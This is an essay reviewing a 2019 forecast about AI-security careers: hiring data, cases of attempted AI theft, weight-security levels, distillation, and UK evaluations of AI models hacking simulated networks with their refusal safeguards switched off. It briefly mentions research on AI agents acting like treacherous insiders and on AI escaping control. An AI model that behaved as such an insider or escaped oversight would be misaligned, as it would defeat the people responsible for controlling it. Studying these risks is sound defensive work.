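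### What employers have advertised

In March 2025, 91 of the 825 jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board were related to information security. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers every AI safety and security posting on the same board between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. Information security was among the main skills for 683 of them, or 18.7 per cent.

In March 2025 the share was 11 per cent (91 of 825 jobs), but the difference doesn't show that demand grew. The 825 jobs covered other causes as well as AI. The 91 were also the jobs listed at one time, while the 683 accumulated over three years, at about 19 a month. If each advertisement stayed up for about five months, a steady 19 a month would keep roughly 91 on the board.

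Six AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek) placed 314 of the 683 postings that called for information security, or almost half. These companies had 645 postings in total, and information security was the most common skill in them, ahead of software engineering (253) and research (239). Anthropic placed about 115 of the 314. The analyst grouped Google DeepMind with the rest of Google, so it has no separate figure.

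These listings are a poor measure of demand, partly because 80,000 Hours chooses what to list. It made information security a top recommendation in April 2023, a few weeks after the data begin, so its staff may have been looking harder for such jobs. It says its staff normally spend less than a minute on a role of a familiar type at a familiar organisation. They include some roles mainly because the work builds skills, and they may miss good roles at large employers that advertise too many to review. An employer can also advertise one post twice, hire several people through one advertisement, or fill a post without advertising.

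A listing also doesn't show that good candidates are scarce. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, complained that each new role on the board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials, and that this "doesn't look 'neglected' at the job level at all". He relied on conversations and forum posts and was writing about the board as a whole, so security may be an exception. Karnofsky thought it was, and said that demand for security people was "crazily out ahead of the supply", though he also said he was no expert on the field.

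*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of hiring needs based on about three years of posts and documents, is less emphatic. Its summary says only that the field "might also need more talent to work on AI security". That is surprisingly weak given how often AI companies advertise security jobs. One possible explanation is that the companies are filling those jobs.

### How many people work there

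The number of people already doing the work would be a better test, but AI companies rarely publish it. Anthropic said in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that around 8 per cent of its employees were working on "security-adjacent areas", and that it expected the share to grow. It didn't give its total headcount there, but 8 per cent would be about 40 people at a company of 500 and about 80 at a company of 1,000.

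Those employees were preparing defences against a wide range of attackers, but not states. Anthropic said the standard it was working towards would not be enough for models whose capabilities would attract or assist state-backed groups. So a good part of this growth was a response to the threat from criminals and other non-state attackers, while the main concern in the 2019 essay was states.

In a more recent, undated advertisement, Anthropic seeks a *Head of Security Risk* to build a team of four to six risk engineers, who will assess dangers across the company. The size of that one sub-team falls within Zabel and Muehlhauser's estimate for the whole world in 2019.

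Some of this work is temporary. For example, the roughly 150 product engineers Anthropic borrowed for its 2026 effort shouldn't count towards a forecast of permanent roles.

### Government jobs

Public institutions had 386 of the postings in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, including 215 at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. Public employers most often asked for policy and research skills. Information security isn't on the list of their most common requirements, and the smallest entry there has 46 postings, so information security presumably had fewer. The smallest entry on the equivalent list for the UK institute has 24.

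The count is low partly because of what these bodies do. A government institute that tests whether a model can hack needs people who understand hacking, but it may advertise for them as researchers or software engineers. Software engineering appears in a third of the UK institute's postings.

The same total includes American agencies and the European Commission, which contains the EU's AI Office. It gives no separate figures for the AI Office or for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the UK institute. In June 2026, 80,000 Hours recommended both the US centre and the UK institute as employers, but said that government roles paid less and made up only "a small fraction" of the field.

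Fewer than one in a hundred people with AI doctorates go into government, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment*. The figure covers AI researchers, not security staff, and it could mean either that governments offer few posts or that good candidates turn them down. Governments employ many security specialists, for instance in signals intelligence, but most don't work mainly on global catastrophic risks.

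### Who counts as working on catastrophic risk

Zabel and Muehlhauser didn't define a GCR-focused role, and the verdict on their forecasts depends heavily on the definition.

Some jobs count under any definition. In May 2026 the effective-altruist *Opportunities Board* listed a technical post at Security Level 5, an organisation named after the highest grade on a scale of protection for AI models that the research institute RAND published in 2024. The job was to design data centres that could withstand attacks by states, and to test their defences. A second post there, helping to write security standards that auditors could check, paid between $140,000 and $230,000. An OpenAI post on the same board suited the 2026 version of the argument, since the job was to work out how an AI agent might behave like a treacherous employee and to build controls against it.

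Other jobs are harder to classify. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, offered $125,000 to $155,000 for an IT and security specialist to manage logins and office systems. 80,000 Hours itself advertised for an *IT Security and Data Privacy Specialist*, and called the role "highly impactful" because a breach could damage its programme and people's trust in it. The daily work in both jobs is ordinary corporate security, and it reduces catastrophic risk only to the extent that their employers do.

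AI companies are the hardest case, because one defence often protects several things. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, apparently a guide for job candidates hosted outside the company's own website, describes nine security teams. Only the description of the team that manages identities and secrets mentions model weights, and it mentions customer data in the same sentence. The other teams protect things such as software, servers and chips. But a thief needs only one way in, so an engineer who secures the chips' built-in software helps protect the weights too. Her employer might want that work done even if it had no interest in catastrophic risk.

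A strict definition would include only jobs aimed mainly at catastrophic threats, such as states stealing AI model weights or an AI system escaping control. In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours used a similar definition and named 21 companies, institutes and funders where people could do such work. An average of two suitable security experts at each would make 42, which is between 25 and 75, and an average of four would make 84. These averages are guesses, and some of the 21 mainly want policy researchers or grantmakers, but large AI companies could easily employ more than four.

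A looser definition would include every security job at a leading AI company. There were 314 such postings in three years. If more than a quarter of them led to a separate, lasting job, the total is already above 75, even without counting anyone hired before March 2023. Some of these hires will have replaced people who left, but the companies also grew a lot in this period.

The loosest definitions include so many people that the forecasts are no longer interesting. Anthropic was hiring 32 specialists to prevent misuse of its models for anything from nuclear weapons to financial fraud, according to OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated news summary in a database of AI incidents. Some of these jobs may involve no computer security. The same may be true of the job OpenAI advertised for a researcher on biological and chemical risks,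 with a base salary of up to $445,000. The UK government's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* found 66 firms in Britain selling security for AI systems, of which 14 did nothing else. These specialist firms typically had about 16 staff in the UK, so they may employ a couple of hundred people in that country alone. Many of them presumably protect banks' chatbots and other commercial products.

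Demand appears to have exceeded 25 people on any reasonable definition, almost three years early. It has probably exceeded 75 if security engineers at AI companies count, but nobody can say with much confidence whether it has if they don't. If anything, the forecasters were too cautious about the number of jobs. Their reasoning is harder to assess, because AI companies also hire security staff for the same reasons as any other fast-growing business with valuable customers.

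### If a hundred people start training

To see how much these numbers matter to somebody choosing a career, suppose 100 people start training and 40 acquire the skills that employers want. Suppose also that every direct role opens once while they are looking, and that half of the roles go to established professionals who never read the 2019 essay. The trainees compete for the other half.

| Direct roles | Roles left for trainees | Trainees who get one | Qualified trainees who miss out |
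|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| 75 | 37 | 37 | 3 |
| 300 | 150 | 40 | 0 |

Someone who starts training has a 12 per cent chance of getting a role if there are 25 roles, 37 per cent if there are 75, and 40 per cent if there are 300. Going from 75 roles to 300 hardly helps trainees because by then a lack of skills, rather than a lack of jobs, limits their chances.

An extra trainee does more good when there are more roles to fill. With 25 roles, a 101st trainee does not increase the number of posts filled, and can only do good by being better than whoever would otherwise have got the job. With 300 roles, 110 of those left for trainees stay empty, so each extra trainee fills 0.4 of a post on average. The same career advice can therefore be nearly useless or quite valuable, depending on the number of roles, which nobody knew in 2019.

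The result also depends on how many established professionals apply. If they take nine roles in ten, the trainees get only 2, 7 or 30 posts. This is the more likely situation at the big AI companies, which pay well enough to attract experienced people. The number of trainees matters too. If 1,000 people train, 400 of them qualify, and half of the 300 roles are open to them, 250 qualified people will not get one.

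In every row of the table, 60 of the 100 never qualify. Zabel and Muehlhauser's reassurance covered only people who gained the skills. Anyone else has to rely on the skills they had before, so it mattered that the essay recommended the switch mainly to people who already had a technical background.

### Is there a well-paid career to fall back on?

The evidence from 2019 appeared to strongly support the fallback claim. (ISC)² reported that the world was short of about 4.07 million cybersecurity workers, nearly 500,000 of them in the United States, and that 65 per cent of organisations in its survey had too few. It calculated that the workforce had to grow by 62 per cent in the United States and by 145 per cent worldwide.

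There are some reasons to doubt the method. (ISC)² surveyed 3,237 people and extrapolated from their answers. Its gap includes estimated future staffing needs as well as current vacancies, so it isn't a count of jobs open at the time. The 145 per cent figure comes from dividing the worldwide gap by a workforce of 2.8 million in only 11 countries, which did not include China or India. Dividing by the worldwide workforce would have given a smaller percentage. (ISC)² also earns money from certifying people who enter the profession.

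Even if the gap was real, it was mainly a shortage of experienced people. The most common worry among respondents, named by 36 per cent, was a lack of skilled or experienced staff. Respondents had spent an average of nine years in IT and five in a security role. An employer who needs someone with that much experience may not want to hire a beginner.

Average pay was also well below the six- to seven-figure sums that Zabel and Muehlhauser had heard top people earned. It was about $90,000 in North America and $69,000 worldwide, and people without a security certificate averaged about $55,000 worldwide. That is a good income, though a software engineer at a large technology company might have earned less by switching.

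When 80,000 Hours promoted the career in 2023, official American projections showed jobs for information security analysts growing by 35 per cent between 2021 and 2031, or about 3 per cent a year. That is rapid growth for an occupation, but the projection dates from before AI agents could do much of the work.

By 2025, ISC2 (formerly styled (ISC)²) had switched from measuring a shortage of people to measuring a shortage of skills, according to a secondhand summary by Tech Jack Solutions. In that summary, 95 per cent of professionals reported skills gaps and 59 per cent called them critical. They most often said they needed AI skills, at 41 per cent, followed by cloud security at 35 per cent. This is encouraging for people who already know both AI and security, but less so for newcomers, because employers can address a skills gap by retraining their own staff.

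Automation may be making it harder to start a career in security. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* describes a shift from doing security tasks by hand to setting goals and limits for AI agents that do them. Cisco has a commercial interest in this prediction because it sells security products, but Anthropic reports something similar internally. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude now writes about 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its software and also reviews code. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

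Clinton cited Amdahl's law to explain why reviews had to speed up as well. Under this law, the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose writing a piece of software takes 80 hours and checking its security takes 20. If AI makes the writing eight times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 30, and checking takes up two-thirds of it. The company then has a strong reason either to hire more checkers or to automate the checking. Anthropic has at least done a lot of automating.

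Routine checking is also how many people learn the trade. If AI agents take it over, employers may still want experts to supervise the agents but offer fewer jobs in which people can gain that expertise. This doesn't prove that entry-level jobs have disappeared, but 80,000 Hours reported in 2026 that AI security already had far more junior than senior people.

The fallback was therefore a better option for someone already working in technology in 2019, who had several years to gain experience before AI agents arrived, than it is for a student starting in 2026. It also protects income more than impact. A trainee who ends up doing security for an online shop has a decent career, but she does little about catastrophic risk unless she donates part of her salary or later moves to a more important employer.

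Bloomfield, who wrote 80,000 Hours' original career review, later warned against training too many security specialists. As interest in AI security grew, people in other parts of IT began asking him how to retrain, and he often advised them to stay where they were. He thought an organisation with an IT team and one security specialist would probably be safer than one with a security team and no other technical staff, because people who build reliable systems prevent many of the problems specialists would otherwise have to fix. Organisations working on AI risk particularly needed people to build and run their cloud systems, including those used to test models.

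The job data fit his view. Of the 314 security postings at AI companies, 129 also listed software engineering. Bloomfield added that people often move between technical fields, and that many people in security started elsewhere. Someone who learns to run cloud systems well can take an infrastructure job now and still move into security later if an AI company needs her there.

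## Did theft become the threat that was predicted, and can it be stopped?

In their 2019 essay, Zabel and Muehlhauser expected states and others to make increasingly sophisticated and well-funded attempts to steal leading AI technology. People have certainly tried to steal it, and a jury has convicted one engineer of doing so. The public evidence that governments are behind these attempts is much weaker.

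### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI supercomputers, in which thousands of chips work together to train a model. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. The first indictment cited more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The files covered Google's own AI chips, the software that coordinates them and a custom networking card.

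While Ding was at Google, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, that November he circulated a document that claimed experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used his Google badge to make it seem he was at the office.

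In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found a former Google engineer guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges (The Indian Express, *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, 2026).

Less than seven months later, on 20 August, the judge threw out that part of the verdict because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, and said the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei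 Ding?*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding in October. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case confirms that AI technology was worth stealing by 2022. But Ding's job gave him access to the files, so he didn't have to hack into anything, and he seems to have wanted them mainly for his own business. He also took designs for the machines that train models, not a trained model. A rival with those designs would still have to obtain the chips and pay for the training.

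### A hacker and a hidden recorder at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

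On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, he also allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reported. If the prosecutors are right, this may be the closest any public case has come to a state spying inside an AI laboratory, although the royal's venture may not be a Saudi government project.

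Spies have also targeted people around the laboratories. The security company Proofpoint believes that a China-aligned group posed as a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal AI policy experts' logins (Stan 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). The group wanted information on export controls and the military uses of AI, and Proofpoint found no confirmed break-in, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic*. This is good evidence that somebody in China wants to know what American policy will be, but it reveals little about attempts to steal models.

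Anthropic disclosed another kind of attempt when it listed its shares in November 2026. In its filing with the financial regulator, it warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Some of the applicants may have been spies. But North Korean IT workers have used false identities to get jobs at many American companies just for the salaries, so the applications may have had nothing to do with AI.

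AI companies evidently take human spies seriously. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times report, wrote that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Meta kept its most advanced AI laboratory in a building that other staff could not enter. The managers who pay for these measures know more about attempted theft than outsiders do, though some of the money no doubt goes on protecting secrets from ordinary competitors.

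### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. In the autumn of 2026, Alper wrote in the Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of stolen weights were known at all. Weaker models have leaked. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week.

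The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and an owner who does notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year. Alper reported that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had written to five AI companies asking for data on every known attempt to get at their weights. Since he had to ask, the public is unlikely to know much about such attempts.

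Jeffrey Ladish said in a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), that most attacks by states are never detected. His evidence was that most names on the NSA's leaked target lists do not appear among publicly disclosed attacks. Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and then led Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI.

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and that the public would hear about one in five such thefts. Having heard of none, she should lower her estimate only to 26 per cent (0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7)). If she thinks the public would hear about four in five, the estimate should fall to 8 per cent. Ladish's point about the NSA suggests that one in five is closer to the truth.

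People did try to steal AI technology, as predicted. The forecast that states would do so in increasingly sophisticated ways is plausible, but the public record can't confirm it. The people known to have taken, or alleged to have sought, secrets from inside a laboratory used a staff account, a messaging system and a recorder, none of which is very sophisticated. But less careful thieves are more likely to be caught, so the known cases may be a poor guide to the rest.

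### Is it futile to defend against a state?

One objection is that a security team is wasting its time if a determined state will get in whatever the company does. Past thefts of information that its owners had strong reasons to protect give this some support. Ladish described how Chinese hackers took plans for the American F-35 fighter, partly through less secure contractors, and stole 22 million personnel records from the US government.

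Wiblin raised the objection with Schneier in 2019, using Amnesty International as his example. In the transcript that Wiblin and Harris published, Schneier accepted that attack is easier than defence and that the NSA would get into somebody's computer if it wanted to. But he said that security is a matter of degree. An attacker has a budget for each target, and the defence works if getting in would cost more than that. Chinese hackers interested in Amnesty also have to think about Taiwan, Hong Kong and the United States, so even modest defences might persuade them to leave Amnesty for later.

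This is much less comforting for a leading AI company, which would be near the top of the list. When Wiblin pointed this out, Schneier fell back on Google's record of resisting states and on his view that secrets don't last. He expected the best AI methods then in use to be out of date within six months. He also doubted that air gaps, which keep computers disconnected from outside networks, would solve the problem. The Stuxnet virus had crossed one to reach an Iranian nuclear facility, and he recalled reading that viruses tended to get into a classified American network within 24 hours.

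Wiblin put a harsher version of this objection to Karnofsky in a 2023 interview that 80,000 Hours later excerpted. He suggested that even the greatest computer security effort in history might only raise the price of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which is "still peanuts to China". In that case, he said, companies should either not train such models or train them inside the NSA's building. Wiblin agreed with the position he was arguing against, but his objection is a good one.

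Karnofsky replied that refusing to train would work only if everyone in the world agreed to it forever. He argued that if the NSA can be secure, a company probably can too with a lot of effort, and good security people would have to work out how. He also rejected the idea that a billion dollars guarantees a successful theft. Spies can botch a difficult operation, he argued, perhaps several times, and by the time they succeed the developer may have a better model. They may also be caught, and if governments had a system for monitoring AI development, they could make the punishment as severe as they liked.

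Suppose a state values a stolen model at $10 billion, and stealing it costs $1 billion with a 90 per cent chance of success. The state can expect to gain $8 billion. Doubling the cost only reduces that gain to $7 billion, which is Wiblin's point. If the cost stays at $1 billion but better security halves the chance of success, the expected gain falls to $3.5 billion. If the state also has a 40 per cent chance of being caught, and being caught would cost it $10 billion, it can expect to lose $0.5 billion, so the theft is not worth attempting.

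The weak point is the punishment, which has been mild so far. Ding is the only person convicted in a prominent AI theft case, and he got less than a year in prison. If the penalty were $100 million instead of $10 billion, the state in the example would go ahead. Ladish explained another disadvantage of being caught. Skilled attackers often rely on "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. These can cost millions of dollars to find, and once defenders notice one in use they can fix it, so the attackers have to find another. That probably won't deter a rich state from attacking a leading laboratory, but it gives the state a reason to choose its targets carefully.

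Karnofsky's argument about delay holds up better. It doesn't depend on governments agreeing on anything, and it applies even if the attacker eventually succeeds, as long as a delay of months matters.

### RAND's security levels and where companies stand

RAND's 2024 scale, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, has five levels, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
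|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets, such as many ransomware gangs |
| SL3 | Well-resourced criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Ladish's view of when a company needs SL5 rather than SL4 is close to Schneier's argument about budgets. He suggested that SL4 might be enough for a company that is number 400 on China's list of targets, but he thought the top AI companies would need SL5 because the best state hackers are likely to make them a priority.

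SL3 is already demanding. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$, which Ladish described as not far from a bunch of teenagers, broke into Nvidia and stole source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. The group used no zero-day vulnerabilities and first got in by deceiving people.

In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most AI laboratories were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. He cited RAND's estimate that the research needed for SL5 might take five years, and guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. He thought a company that spent so much would fall behind careless rivals, so commercial incentives might be strong enough to produce SL3, or SL4 at some companies, but not SL5. He was still fairly optimistic that the problem could be solved, because it needs no new fundamental science.

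His estimate is old now, and outsiders still have to rely on company statements and leaks. According to a 2026 article on NDTV, five people familiar with OpenAI said employees had warned its leaders about lax security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Anyone who could access OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many of its projects, and some of the staff who complained came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

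OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection. Unnamed people with complaints may give a one-sided picture. But one of the article's sources said that in August 2026 OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, which suggests that its managers also thought there was a lot to fix.

Anthropic's decision in 2026 to take engineers off its products and strengthen its defences also suggests that AI companies had not reached SL5, since a company already at that level would hardly need to do this in a hurry. The companies' defences are probably better than in 2024 and probably still too weak to stop a top state that really wanted a model, but it is hard to say more than that.

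The futility objection applies mainly to the best-resourced states, so it is less discouraging than it sounds for somebody deciding whether to work there. A company at SL3 still has plenty of work to do that would keep out weaker states and slow stronger ones. Karnofsky said that much of the job is getting companies to do things everyone already knows they should do, which is tedious and takes many attempts.

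### Copying a model without breaking in

A more serious problem with the argument from theft may be that a rival can get much of what it wants without stealing the weights. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, requires only an account with the other company.

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic accused seven China-based laboratories of using replies from its Claude models to train their own. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The exchanges peaked at nearly three million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly used a subtler method, passing their own customers' live conversations to Claude and using the replies as training data.

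The company making these accusations loses money when others copy it, but the American government makes similar ones. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US agency for cyber defence, warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China cited federal findings that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do this.

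Distillation supports the 2019 forecast if it counts as theft. Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote about "intellectual property", which is arguably broad enough, and 151 million exchanges would be a large and expensive effort. But distillation weakens their career advice, because guards, background checks and isolated servers do nothing against a paying customer. The useful defences are checking who customers are and spotting suspicious patterns of use. But even the peak, roughly 850 exchanges per account per day, would look fairly normal for a business that had built Claude into its own software. Security staff can help with these defences, but the work is different from keeping intruders out.

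The scale of the alleged copying also suggests that Alibaba probably didn't have Claude's weights, at least for the model it was allegedly copying. With the weights, it could have run the model on its own computers and collected as many answers as it liked, without creating thousands of accounts that Anthropic could detect. A Chinese intelligence agency might still have had the weights and not shared them.

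### What a thief gains from a four-month lead and a two-year lead

Open-weight models are an even easier substitute for theft, because anybody can download them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. The House Homeland Security Committee gave a similar figure for the ability to build complete cyberattack tools. In September 2026 an unnamed American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could do this about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. The committee added that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

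The value of a stolen model depends on how soon the thief would have had an equally good one anyway. Suppose a developer finishes a model in month 0. With weak security, a rival steals it in month 1 and can use it immediately. Strong security delays the theft until month 6.

| | Rival four months behind | Rival two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| Has an equally good model without theft | Month 4 | Month 24 |
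| Time gained by theft in month 1 | 3 months | 23 months |
| Time gained by theft in month 6 | None | 18 months |

Even if strong security only delays the theft, the close rival gains nothing, because the stolen model is obsolete when it arrives. But the theft would have gained that rival only three months. The distant rival has far more to gain, and a five-month delay removes only about a fifth of that gain, so a developer who fears the distant rival has to prevent the theft altogether.

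The second column looks more like the danger most people fear from a reckless group stealing a powerful model. But while open-weight models stay four months behind, few groups with enough computers to run a large model are really two years behind. Even if they lack the staff to develop a better model, they can download one nearly as good as a laboratory's latest without breaking in. The lag was already short in 2019, when Gokaslan and Cohen reproduced GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced it.

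The argument from theft still has some merit, because a few months can matter a great deal. A thief who took Mythos in April 2026 could have exploited flaws before the Firefox team and others repaired them, while someone who waited for Zhipu's model in September would have found fewer left. A thief who steals every new model would also stay one month behind indefinitely. Three months may matter more if AI systems speed up AI research.

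Chinese laboratories could also fall further behind. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't follow American ones so closely. If American companies get better at blocking distillation, the weights will become more valuable to anyone who can no longer copy the outputs, so preventing theft will become more important.

Chinese developers may not keep publishing their best models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones. For a country or group that relies on downloading models, that could lengthen the lag behind the leading developers from four months to a year or more, and stealing a model would then save it more time.

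## Automated hacking and cryptographic verification: the research predictions

Leading AI models are worth stealing in 2026 partly because they can break into computers. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser included automated hacking in a short list of ways that researchers, as opposed to people defending an organisation, might use security skills. They did not give it as a reason to guard the models.

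The first use was in alignment research, which some researchers thought would benefit from the security mindset that practitioners often have. Zabel and Muehlhauser referred readers to several essays and to two dialogues by Yudkowsky for the reasoning.

They also reported a forecast from "some researchers" that automated cyberattack and defence might be one of the most plausible ways for AI to transform the world before AGI exists. They left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more, and thought that people with security expertise who cared about global catastrophes could help find out. Finally, they suggested that AI projects and states might use cryptography to prove facts about themselves to one another.

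### Schneier's forecast about software flaws

In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published four months after the essay, Schneier complained that attacks happen at the speed of computers, while defence often happens at the speed of people. He thought machines could take over the search for vulnerabilities, which are plentiful because "we're terrible at writing secure code". Attackers and defenders would both have such tools, but a defender who finds a flaw can remove it so that no one can exploit it. Once software companies build the search into their programming tools, they could remove flaws before releasing a program. Schneier thought software vulnerabilities might be "a thing of the past" in 5, 10 or 20 years.

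He expected a "very bad intermediate time" first, because the software already in use was written without these tools. Some of it, such as the software in a cheap router, has no engineers to fix it. For those devices, he imagined other systems on the network that would recognise and block attempts to exploit a known flaw.

### How fast the models improved

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most useful measurements, because it gives the same tests to successive models. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated how long a human expert would need for each task in a set of hacking exercises. It timed real experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. It then worked out the length of task that each model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

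In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the test is now too easy to measure the latest models' full ability. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used different tasks and ten professional testers and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities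 are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Together, the two estimates show that progress was fast, but neither establishes the current rate.

These exercises mostly test one skill at a time. A real attack has many stages, and a mistake at any stage can end the attack. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

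That network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

### The test that was supposed to last

AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps British organisations defend themselves. It had much stronger protection, and its designers had not planted a route for an attacker to find. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

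On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure in the headlines. According to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the $200 an hour that a commenter quoted under the 2019 essay, $168 would pay a security consultant for about 50 minutes.

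The results have many caveats. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. It also disabled one of the network's standard protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies now depend on.

The most important caveat is that nobody was defending the simulated network. In the median run, a security team would have had 15 hours to notice something was wrong. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But the network may have been more secure than many real ones.

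AISI also saw new behaviour from the models, which formed hypotheses about the systems in front of them, designed experiments to test these and built their own tools. A month earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had expected a surge in attacks "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because it could exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, as The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reported. He may still be right about most victims, since an attacker doesn't need original research if the target hasn't updated its software for three years.

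### OpenAI's Critical designation

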